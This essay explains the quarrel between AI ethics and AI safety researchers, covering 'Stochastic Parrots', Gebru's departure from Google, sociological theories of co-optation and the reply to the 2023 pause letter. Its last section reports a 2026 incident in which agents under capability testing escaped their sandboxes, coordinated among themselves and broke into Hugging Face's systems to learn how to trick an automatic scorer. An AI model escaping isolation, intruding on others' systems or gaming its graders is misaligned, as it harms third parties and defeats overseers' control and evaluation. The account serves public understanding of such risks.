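# AI ethics researchers' charges of co-optation against warnings of human extinction from AI

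## Who are the AI ethics researchers and the safety advocates?

Two communities of researchers study the harms of artificial intelligence, and they have been on bad terms for years. AI ethics researchers study the discrimination, exploited labour, surveillance and concentrated power that come with systems already in use. AI safety researchers try to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, and many of them fear that a future system could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Two open letters brought this fear to a wide public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months, and more than 30,000 people signed. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction, and its signatories included the heads of OpenAI,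 Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Many ethics researchers responded that warnings of human extinction from AI distract from present harms, serve the companies that build AI, and rest on a suspect ideology. They also accused safety advocates of co-optation, meaning that the advocates borrow the ethicists' own concerns for another cause. "Safety advocates" here means the people and organisations that campaign in public on catastrophic risk. The term does not cover all safety researchers, many of whom never sign an open letter.

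### What each field studies, and who pays for it

AI ethics and AI safety differ mostly in emphasis, according to the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself largely on the safety side. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists the concerns of AI ethics as biased systems and their effect on social justice, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and the carbon footprint of large models. AI safety, he writes, deals with what happens once machines become capable enough to rival humanity for control. As an example of an AI ethics problem, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, described a system that refuses women the credit limit it would grant a man with identical qualifications. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "safety" used to cover practical matters such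 as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, before a newer field adopted the word for the problem of "alignment", or getting AI systems to do what people want them to do.

Ethics researchers have two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Safety research is harder to locate. Häggström's bibliography, a fair sample of it, lists books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), preprints, company documents, posts on the web forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and an occasional article in *Science*.

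The two literatures also have different origins. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the ethics side to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, and the safety side to mid-twentieth-century problems of control and to a community that formed around preventing human extinction. The two groups also differ in method. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of science, finds that safety researchers tend to treat a model as a device with inputs and outputs, whose performance they can score, while ethics researchers look at the institutions and people around the model and at the values built into it. Researchers from the two groups can therefore disagree about what a test of the same chatbot measures.

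Both fields receive money from the industry they study. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington said that many of the leading ethics experts worked at large technology companies because the money was there. Universities and charitable foundations support others. AI companies also run safety teams, but wealthy donors play a larger part in funding safety work than ethics research. Bristow and colleagues cite Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 reporting for Politico on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington and on the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's funding of AI policy. Ethics researchers complain that the safety side is richer, better organised and more successful at recruiting students. Some safety advocates dispute that any such imbalance exists.

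### Existential risk, longtermism and Effective Altruism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In the dispute over AI, the term mostly means extinction. Bristow and colleagues note that some ethics researchers use it more broadly, for anything that threatens the existence of a particular person or community, so the two sides can disagree about whether AI "poses an existential risk" while talking about different things.

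Häggström's version of the argument for taking extinction seriously has two parts. First, it is possible to build a machine vastly better than any human at whatever it takes to gain power over the world, and people may do so before long. Second, unless its makers take great care, such a machine may end up with goals of its own and put them before human welfare. Häggström supports the second part with two theses. One is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine need not be benevolent. The other is that certain intermediate goals are useful for nearly every final goal. A machine can achieve nothing once it is switched off and can achieve more with more resources, so one should expect a capable machine to resist shutdown and gather resources, whatever its final goal. He concedes that nobody has proved this, but thinks it would be foolish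 to ignore. Most ethics critics reject the conclusion because they consider the chance of an uncontrollable machine negligible, if not zero, for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues regard this disagreement as a root of the whole dispute, because so much else depends on it, including how urgent the matter is, who deserves the money, and whether the other side is sincere.

Effective Altruism is a community and a strand of moral philosophy devoted to doing the most good one can with the resources one has. Many safety researchers come from it and from its offshoot longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Bristow and colleagues loosely describe longtermism as giving a person in the far future the same moral weight as a person alive today. Equal weight alone doesn't make the long-run future a priority. Longtermists also hold that there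 may be an enormous number of future people and that we can act now to improve their lives, above all by making sure they get to exist. Preventing extinction therefore ranks near the top of their priorities.

People can fear AI without accepting the longtermist argument. If a machine might kill everyone now alive, concern for oneself and one's children is reason enough to worry. Häggström still believes the longtermist argument, but he has grown less keen on using it in public for this reason. Even if someone refuted longtermism, the strength of the warning about extinction would still depend on how likely extinction is.

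### "Stochastic Parrots" and the departures from Google

The best-known work on the ethics side is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a conference paper about language models, the programs that learn to predict text from enormous quantities of it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) wrote it in the GPT-3 era, almost two years before ChatGPT. They asked whether such models could be too big and raised four complaints.

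The first was environmental harm. They cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. That procedure included a computationally intensive automated search for a good model design; an ordinary training run of BERT, a Google model, took about as much energy as a flight across America. They added that the people harmed by damage to the climate seldom benefit from the models. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar models for their language, Dhivehi.

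Their second complaint was that training text scraped from the internet is large but not representative. The makers of GPT-2 collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey two-thirds of American Reddit users were men and nearly as many were under thirty. Cleaning can make a collection even less representative. The makers of one widely used collection removed every page containing any of some 400 "bad words", most of them sexual, which excluded pornography but also pages written by and for gay and transgender people. And when a collection is too large to document, nobody can trace a harm back to its source. Bender and colleagues therefore proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

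Third, they argued that the race for high scores on language tests drew effort away from better research. Models succeed on such tests, they said, by manipulating the form of language with no access to its meaning. They compared a language model to a parrot because, in their view, it stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, and the reader supplies any sense in the result. This led to their fourth complaint, that fluent text with nobody answerable for it misleads people. They mentioned a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them", and they warned that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment forums with sympathetic voices.

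None of these harms requires a machine to escape human control, and a safety researcher could also list misuse by extremists as a concern. But the claim that language models have no grasp of meaning bears directly on the extinction debate, because a reader who accepts it has little reason to think a bigger language model is a step toward a machine that plans. The two camps disagree about how well that claim has held up.

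The paper led to the end of Timnit Gebru's job at Google. Gebru, a computer scientist known for showing that facial recognition is less accurate for women and people of colour, led the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had forced her out. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports the reasons Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, gave: the draft ignored too much relevant research, and its authors had allowed only a day for internal review. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, replied that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

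Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions and spoke of agreeing on a last date at Google if the company did not meet them. Dean took this as a resignation. The Next Web's *Backlash intensifies* quotes him as writing that Google accepted and respected her decision. Gebru denied having resigned. Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper* quotes a post saying she had asked for simple conditions and meant to discuss them after her holiday. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

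Google fired Mitchell within three months. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported that Mitchell had used software to search her emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, and that Google had then locked her out of its network. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. When the paper appeared in March 2021, its fourth author was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender (2022), in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, lists Margaret Mitchell and three other colleagues among the people who did the work.

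Google's grounds for dismissing Mitchell were different from its objections to the paper, and the two cases are not equally good evidence of censorship. But people in the field saw that ethics researchers had criticised a product line on which the company's revenue depended, and that both leaders of the team were gone by the end of the winter. When executives of AI companies began to speak gravely about human extinction, people who remembered this were not inclined to take them at their word.

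On 2 December 2021, a year to the day after her announcement, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). She wanted research free of the incentives of industry and, as The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research* (2021) reports, of the elite universities close to it. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*, she said that people have raised AI to a "superhuman level" and so come to believe that it is inevitable and beyond their control, a theme that recurs in the later quarrel.

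### A quarrel older than 2023

The dispute predates the open letters. By January 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the camps were far enough apart to publish an appeal in *Nature Machine Intelligence* to bridge near-term and long-term concerns. In August 2022 Piper described two factions that, according to the excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce* (2022), "sometimes stridently dislike each other". She reported the ethicists' complaint, which would be familiar a year later, that the alignment people ignore real problems in favour of future ones that may never arrive, and often do not know what the ethics people are working on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and formerly policy director at OpenAI, had just made a similar criticism, writing that some people in long-term AI policy "tend to ignore,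 minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms.

In November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in a lecture that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant almost the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities despised each other, and he compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's Life of Brian. Häggström, who recounts the lecture, thinks the joke is exaggerated but more accurate than he would like.

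### More than two camps

Still, dividing people into two opposing camps is too simple. Bristow and colleagues describe this division at length in order to criticize it, and they capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to show that they mean the stereotypes. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, whether anybody can still steer the technology, and whether talk of extinction is good for business. A person's answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict their answer to another. Many positions belong to neither camp, including those of computer security specialists, open-source programmers, regulators, and most of the world outside the rich countries. Both camps also think that technology companies do not take their responsibilities seriously, want regulation, and support many of the same proposals.

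Emily Bender rejects the picture for another reason. In a July 2023 post, which OODA Loop reprinted in part, she called talk of a "schism" between safety and ethics ahistorical. A schism divides a group that was once united, and the separate origins of the two fields suggest that she has a point. But she still divides the two sides, contrasting people frightened by fantasies of all-powerful machines with people who address actual harms, and she denies the first group's legitimacy.

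Bristow and colleagues give a useful account of the grievances, showing that the stereotypes circulate and that they misdescribe many people. As they state in their published abstract, they drew heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, where the angriest people write most. They also withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every complaint. Their account does not establish how many ethics researchers hold any given view, which is a reason to attribute each accusation to whoever made it.

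One group outside the two camps causes particular confusion because its members also dismiss the risk of extinction. Häggström calls them accelerationists and names the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. They fear that caution and regulation will delay the benefits of AI. The most militant of them, the effective accelerationists, hold that the only ethical course is to develop the technology as fast as possible. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* reports their argument that anyone who puts up guardrails is no better than a murderer, since the delay might deprive us of some lifesaving invention.

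A public debate in June 2023 shows how the confusion arises. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI poses no existential threat, against the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. Häggström counts Mitchell, who is not the Margaret Mitchell of the Google affair, among the AI ethicists. Had the motion been about binding rules for AI companies, the ethicists would naturally have sided with Bengio and Tegmark, leaving the accelerationists on their own. Ethics researchers who dismiss extinction usually do so to get regulators to look at what companies are doing today, while accelerationists who dismiss it would prefer that regulators leave the companies alone.

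## What would count as co-optation?

An ethics researcher who wants regulators to look at what companies are doing today may feel robbed when a campaign to prevent human extinction cites her work, but accusing the campaign of co-optation is a more specific claim. Sociologists have used the word since the 1940s for one way organisations deal with potential opponents, and their work gives some idea of what evidence the accusation needs.

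### What sociologists mean by it

Philip Selznick gave the word its modern sense in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), where he defined co-optation as taking new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making in order to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The book is a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that Congress set up in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. The agency's directors promised to work through local institutions, which in farming meant the state agricultural colleges and their advisers, who were close to the better-off farmers. The Authority gained powerful local allies by letting the colleges run its agricultural programme, but it ended up siding with them against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers.

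Selznick used the term informal co-optation for cases where an organisation gives up real power to a strong outside group. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a seat and a share of the public responsibility for its decisions, but still makes them itself. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) identifies Selznick's book as the origin of a line of research that treats organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power.

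By this standard, Google's ethical AI team is a better candidate for formal co-optation than any open letter. The company gave well-known critics a team to lead but kept control of the internal review of their papers. If this was co-optation, it failed, because it did not stop their criticism.

William Gamson defined co-optation from the protesters' side. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he examined whether the opponents of 53 American protest groups came to accept each group as a legitimate voice for the people it represented, and whether those people gained anything new. Some groups won both acceptance and gains, and some won neither. Gamson called it co-optation when a group won acceptance without gains, and preemption when it won gains without acceptance. For example, a campaign might win better pay for data workers but give the researchers who study them a grievance by never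 speaking to them.

Co-optation can also be gradual and partial. Coy and Hedeen's *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) follows the American community mediation movement, which began in the late 1970s. Its founders thought courts were slow, expensive and unresponsive to local needs, and they wanted an alternative that relied on volunteers and local control. Over the next 25 years, mediation centres became increasingly entangled with the court system they had meant to avoid. Coy and Hedeen divide this process into four stages and stress the decisions and dilemmas that individual mediators faced. So one can ask how far co-optation has gone, as well as whether it has happened.

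In these cases a stronger body absorbs people or their projects, but an argument can also be co-opted. In *How the Right Usurped the Queer Agenda*, Burke and Bernstein (2014) studied gay-rights politics in Vermont, where radical queer arguments had faded from public debate. They argue that conservative opponents of gay rights took over parts of the radicals' arguments and turned them against their original purpose. The radicals' position then became harder to hold, and it disappeared even from the alternative gay press. The usual explanations had instead blamed mainstream gay-rights activists for silencing the radicals, or the movement's reliance on lawsuits.

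The theory does not fit the AI dispute perfectly. Safety advocates are not a government agency, and most of them do not oppose action against biased algorithms in the way that Vermont's conservatives opposed gay rights. The theory also assumes that they have more money and influence than the ethics researchers, which some of them dispute. Still, an organisation can weaken a criticism without being hostile to it. It may be enough for officials to think somebody has already dealt with the problem.

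### Taking ideas and leaving the people out

A campaign can use people's ideas without inviting them to take part. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, describes two ways this can harm people who already have little power. In the first, which she calls detachment, their ideas reach a wide audience that no longer connects the ideas with them. In the second, misdirection, the benefits go mostly to people who were already better off. She reserves the term "epistemic appropriation" for cases that involve both harms.

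One of Davis's examples is Sojourner Truth, the abolitionist and women's rights campaigner, who was born into slavery and could not read or write. In 1863 the novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe published a magazine article about Truth's visit to her ten years earlier. Stowe gave Truth, a native of New York State, an artificial dialect and an exotic African air, and told readers that Truth was dead, though she lived for another twenty years. Stowe probably earned two hundred dollars for the article, while Truth lived by selling her biography, which she had dictated to another white woman, Olive Gilbert, at twenty-five cents a copy. Davis allows that the difference in power between Truth and Gilbert may have caused other problems, but she considers theirs a different kind of relationship because Truth owned the book and kept the profits.

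Davis's account could also apply to ethics researchers. She describes university researchers who visit poor schools to study how poverty affects learning. They obtain consent, protect everyone's anonymity, and get publications, jobs and promotions from the work. The parents, pupils and teachers receive neither payment nor credit, and if the research ever improves the schools, it may do so only after the pupils have grown up. A sociologist who interviews badly paid data workers could be in the same position as these researchers, and she might be open to the complaint she makes against a safety campaign that cites her.

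Crediting the source may not be enough either. Podosky's *Rethinking Epistemic Appropriation* (2021) argues that Davis's definition leaves out cases in which an idea becomes obscured as it passes from one community to another. A campaign could cite the right author and still use her term in a way that obscures what her colleagues meant by it.

### Four charges that are easy to confuse

Critics who accuse safety advocates of appropriation mean that the advocates use the ethicists' findings or language for their own ends, without getting the ethicists' consent or giving them a share in the decisions. These critics often also charge that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, serve the AI companies and rest on a suspect ideology.

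Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, show how easily different complaints about co-optation get mixed together. Writing for the AI Now Institute, they accuse the field of AI safety of "appropriation and co-option", but the terms they want to reclaim come from safety engineers, who assess nuclear plants and weapons systems. To these engineers, "safety" means keeping a system from harming people or its surroundings. Khlaaf and West say that AI researchers have confused it with "alignment" or with what a model can do, and have similarly stripped "safety cases" and "red-teaming" of their substance. They add that the new definitions speed up the military's adoption of AI, and that technologists justify the rush with speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race with China.

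The complaint about vocabulary could be right even if the vocabulary never led an army to buy a model. Blaming industry laboratories and safety organisations together for the rush is also odd, because one of the best-known safety organisations had asked the laboratories to stop for six months. Khlaaf and West make a stronger complaint about who decides how much risk to accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate a risk and let society decide how much of it to accept. In Khlaaf and West's view, AI technologists now do both. This is a complaint about power, which was Selznick's subject.

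Any of the four charges can be true while the others are false. A philosopher who writes only about extinction may draw newspaper coverage away from present harms, but she takes nothing from the ethicists. A chief executive who doesn't believe in longtermism can still lobby for a licence that only his company can afford. If a longtermist foundation pays for audits of welfare algorithms and doesn't interfere with the auditors, even someone who thinks longtermism is bad philosophy has no reason to distrust the audits.

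The charges of distraction and appropriation are in tension. Safety advocates who appropriate a present harm have to talk about it, whereas the distraction argument says they keep people from hearing about it. A movement could do each at different times, or mention low pay briefly to hold an audience for something else. But anyone who makes both charges about the same paragraph of the same letter needs to explain how both can be true.

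Only appropriation can amount to co-optation of the ethicists in the strict sense, because the other charges don't involve taking anything from them. A company may co-opt safety advocates by hiring them or adopting their vocabulary, but then the advocates lose, not the ethicists. Appropriation counts as co-optation only if it also blunts the ethicists' criticism and leaves control with those who already had it.

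### Four tests for a bridging gesture

A bridging gesture is a public act by which safety advocates link their cause to present harms, such as a citation, a joint letter or a shared demand. The theory suggests four questions to ask about one:

1. Did the advocates consult the researchers whose work they used?
2. Did those researchers gain a say in what the campaign does?
3. Did the campaign's demands change?
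4. Did the commitment last once it had a cost?

Davis raises the question of consultation. Scholars cite one another without asking, and they should remain free to do so. But a researcher can reasonably expect to be consulted when a campaign uses her finding to support a policy she may oppose, or when it claims to speak for the people she studied. In the second case, the campaign should probably consult those people too.

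Selznick's formal co-optation shows that an organization can consult people without giving them power, so one has to ask whether the researchers could change the text or block its release. The question about demands follows from Gamson's distinction between acceptance and gains. It also helps to detect what happened in Vermont, because a campaign that repeats a criticism while asking for something unrelated has kept the criticism's content but dropped its purpose.

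Asking about sacrifice allows for how slowly the mediation movement changed. More simply, it helps distinguish a committed ally from an opportunist. Both will add a sentence about bias to an open letter, because doing so is easy. The difference becomes clear when a donor objects, or when a politician offers half of what the campaign wants on condition that it drops the other half.

A gesture may pass some of these tests and fail others. If the advocates invite ethics researchers onto a panel and nothing else changes, they have given acceptance without gains, which Gamson would have called co-optation. If they consult nobody but fight for years for a demand the ethicists also make, and win it, the result is closer to preemption, and it advances the ethicists' cause even though they may resent it.

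None of the tests depends on whether the advocates mean well. Davis shows why with the case of John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor. In 1851 the *Westminster Review* published "The Enfranchisement of Women" under Mill's name, though many scholars now believe that Taylor wrote all of it. Davis does not think Mill was exploiting her. He admired her mind, and she presumably agreed to the arrangement, since both seem to have doubted that the British public would listen to a woman. The essay probably found more readers under his name, but later commentators treated its ideas as evidence of his ability and belittled hers. Mill had also written to Taylor in delight about a women's rights convention in Massachusetts, remarking twice that most of the speakers were women but naming only men.

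A sincere ally can appropriate someone's work, even with permission. A company can also benefit data workers for cynical reasons, such as by raising their pay to improve its reputation. Some scholars distrust the idea of co-optation because it invites outsiders to judge how authentic an activist is. Guevara Fino (2025) replies in *The inner struggle* that moral judgement is already part of how activists experience co-optation, and that people care whether they are acting as the kind of person they hope to be. That may well be true of a safety advocate who wonders whether she has used someone, and her sincerity is some guide to what she will do next. But the person whose work she used can't tell from her sincerity whether anything has changed.

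### An invented petition

Suppose a campaign wants governments to ban the training of any AI model larger than today's. Its petition says that AI companies already treat people as disposable, and it accurately cites a study in which a sociologist interviewed eighty people who label violent images for very low pay. The petition asks for a moratorium and inspectors to enforce it, but makes no demands about pay.

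The sociologist learns of the petition from a journalist. The organisers did not consult her. This would matter little if they had wanted only a fact, but they wanted the sympathy it arouses for the workers, who had agreed to talk about their working conditions, not about a moratorium. Neither she nor the workers had any say in the text. If the organisers now invited her to sign it unchanged, she could add her name but would still have no influence over the petition.

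The most serious failure is that the petition does not demand better pay for the workers. There was room for a sentence on pay even in a short petition. It is also far from clear that the workers would benefit from a moratorium, though an organiser might argue that it would restrain the companies that underpay them. If companies train fewer models, they may need fewer people to label images, and the eighty interviews would then have helped to put the interviewees out of work. The organisers also promised the workers nothing, so they have no commitment to keep at their own expense.

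This is appropriation, and it can happen without any of the other three faults. The organisers might be worried parents with no interest in longtermism, the companies might hate the petition, and the study might get more readers than ever. It would also be co-optation if the petition weakened the sociologist's criticism, for example if she asked a minister for a legal minimum rate and the minister replied that the moratorium bill already deals with data workers.

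Now suppose the organisers hear her complaint, rewrite the petition with her and some of the workers, and add the minimum rate. A year later the minister offers to back the moratorium if they drop the pay clause, because the labelling contractors dislike it. The organisers believe the moratorium may save everyone's life, including the labellers', so they have a sincere and even respectable reason to accept. If they do, the workers will have contributed their story to the campaign and received nothing for it.

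## Why did the authors of "Stochastic Parrots" reject the 2023 pause letter?

AI safety campaigners cited the ethics paper "Stochastic Parrots" in the first footnote of their March 2023 pause letter, but the paper's authors publicly rejected the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, but their main objection was that it described AI systems as powerful minds. In their view, this exaggerated what the systems could do and drew blame away from the companies that build them.

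### What the letter asked for, and what it cited

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that developers followed them. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm from AI, and public money for technical safety research. It proposed watermarks and records of where files came from to help people tell real media from synthetic media.

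The pause letter presents the dangers as four questions. Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda? Should we automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones? Should we develop nonhuman minds that might replace us? Should we risk losing control of our civilization? Propaganda was already a problem in 2023, and some people were losing work to AI. But the letter omits racial and sexual bias, the pay of data workers, and the use of artists' work without permission.

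The letter cites "Stochastic Parrots" in its first sentence, where the signatories state that extensive research shows AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The footnote lists twelve works alphabetically, with Bender's paper first and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* second. Bender and her co-authors did argue that language models harm people, but they also argued that such models have no access to meaning, so their paper doesn't support the idea that a language model's intelligence could rival a human's.

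Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the practice in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said that citing someone implies only that she endorses that one sentence, not the whole letter. This rule is stricter than the one most scholars follow, since people often cite a finding whose author would dislike their conclusion. By Tegmark's own rule, the letter was wrong to cite "Stochastic Parrots" for a sentence its authors did not endorse.

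Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work is cited in the same footnote, had a similar complaint. She can hardly have objected because she dismissed existential risk, since she had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change. AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", she told Reuters. The footnote also cited Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who stood by the letter.

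### The authors' reply

On 31 March, three days after the letter appeared, DAIR (2023) published a reply titled *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, it came from Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major.

The four began by agreeing with several of the letter's recommendations, such as provenance and watermarking, and noted that they had proposed these measures themselves in 2021. They also agreed that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI. But they did not want academics to make them either, since most of the academics enjoying the AI boom depended on money from Silicon Valley.

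In their view, fearmongering and hype overshadowed the good proposals. They complained that the letter steered discussion toward the hypothetical risks of imagined "powerful digital minds", a focus they blamed on longtermism, and that it addressed none of the ongoing harms. They listed three:

1. the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft" for the profit of a few companies;
2. the explosion of synthetic media, which reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information;
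3. the concentration of power in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

The charge of hype has some merit. The letter's two sources for the claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" are OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute wanted to restrain the industry but had relied on the industry's account of its product. The institute replied the same day, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that machines able to match people at almost any task were possible and might come sooner than many expected. It conceded that it might be wrong, but said the consequences would be profound if it was right. That is a sensible reason to prepare for such machines, but a weaker one for describing the systems of 2023 as "digital minds".

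The four cared about that phrase because they thought it obscured who was accountable. If people describe a chatbot as a mind, readers may imagine a sentient being behind the text. They will then trust the text too readily, and when it does harm they will blame the machine rather than the people who chose the training data, tested the product and decided to sell it. The four concluded that accountability lies with the builders of these "artifacts" and never with the artifacts themselves. Bender was still making the argument in June 2026, when she and Nanna Inie published advice in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 on how to talk about AI without making it sound human.

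They were right about who should be accountable, but that doesn't depend on the machine being weak or mindless. In many legal systems, a person who keeps a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes, even if she took every precaution, because tigers are dangerous and hard to control. One can hold the maker of a powerful AI system responsible for the same reason. The pause letter asked for liability and also warned that not even the creators of these systems could reliably control them. The critics' argument is therefore best understood as a prediction that readers who hear about a powerful artificial mind may forget the company behind it. That may be a good prediction, but the critics gave no evidence for it in their statement.

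In a footnote to their reply, the four objected to how the letter described eugenics. The signatories had written that society has paused other technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects", and gave human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. The four replied that eugenics is a real practice that has done harm since the nineteenth century and still does. They were right that "potentially" is a poor word for it, but the signatories cited eugenics as something society was right to stop, so the wording is evidence of careless drafting, not of sympathy for eugenics.

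The authors wanted the law to ensure that people always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and to make companies document and disclose their training data and model designs. They also wanted companies to answer for what their products produce, and the people AI affects most to have a say. They mentioned immigrants who face automated surveillance at borders, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI models, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers who struggle to pay their bills.

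They neither asked for a pause nor exactly opposed one. They wrote that the race to build larger systems is not a fixed path on which we can choose only how fast to run. This is a reasonable criticism of a six-month pause, which would slow the race but leave the same companies to choose its direction when it resumed. But the letter's signatories did not treat the race as inevitable either, since they had also asked for regulators and certification.

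The authors' serious charges in the statement concerned distraction, hype, a dangerous ideology and the power of a few companies. They did not use the word "co-optation" or complain that the letter had cited them. They mentioned their paper only to point out that they had made some of the same recommendations earlier and had already warned against inflated language. The remark about recommendations comes closest to a charge of appropriation, and it is mild.

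Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, told Reuters that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted and so promoted priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added. She also thought it unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute had a decent answer to this last point. Regulators could set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, which is a rough guide to its power.

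The institute also denied that it was indifferent to present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, damage to labour and environmental degradation, thanked the scholars who work on them, and mentioned its support for the European Union's AI Act. This covers much of what the four said was missing, but it appeared in a separate FAQ with a disclaimer that the signatories did not necessarily agree with it. Thousands of people signed the letter's warning about nonhuman minds, but doing so did not commit them to any statement about discrimination.

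According to the same document, the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several nonprofits. The document names no author of "Stochastic Parrots" among the people consulted.

### Did the letter address none of the ongoing harms?

The authors' claim that the letter addressed "none" of the present harms is too strong. They counted the explosion of synthetic media among those harms, yet a few lines earlier they had praised the letter's proposal for watermarking such media. The letter also warned about propaganda, and Bender said she was glad it had raised that question, in the same Twitter thread where she called some of its claims "unhinged." Watermarks do nothing about the stereotypes in synthetic text and pictures, but the letter did address part of the harm.

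They were right that the letter neglects the exploitation of workers. Its line about jobs concerns people whom machines might replace, and it offers nothing to workers who already label violent images and need better pay and counselling. The letter also doesn't mention the unauthorised use of other people's work to train models, although the liability for AI harm that it proposes might conceivably help an artist who sued.

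The third harm, concentrated power, is harder to judge. The letter objects to unelected technology leaders making decisions for everyone, and regulators with the authority to stop a training run would limit what those leaders could do. But it invites only the laboratories and independent experts to write the new safety rules. It doesn't mention border surveillance, gig work or the other matters on the authors' list, and it gives the people who live with them no part in writing the rules.

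The pause would have done little for anyone already suffering harm. The institute said the pause would not apply to systems already on the market, so a company could have kept selling a biased model throughout the six months. The new regulators might have dealt with that company eventually. A fair version of the authors' complaint is that the letter covered some present harms, mostly in passing, but its central demand was about something else.

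### Are the risks only hypothetical?

In 2023, critics could reasonably call an AI system's escape from its makers' control hypothetical, but that was a weak objection to a letter about systems that nobody had built yet. Such an escape happened on a modest scale in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she criticised the letter.

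OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI agent, a model that works on a computer by itself, has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The company had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a "sandbox", a virtual computer that should have cut it off from the internet and from other agents. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898.

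Two staff members of METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents got round their isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Their effort was wasted because OpenAI was not using the check they were trying to evade.

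The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. The company's safeguards were outside their remit. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators reported that it made no important redactions beyond those they noted. They took no payment.

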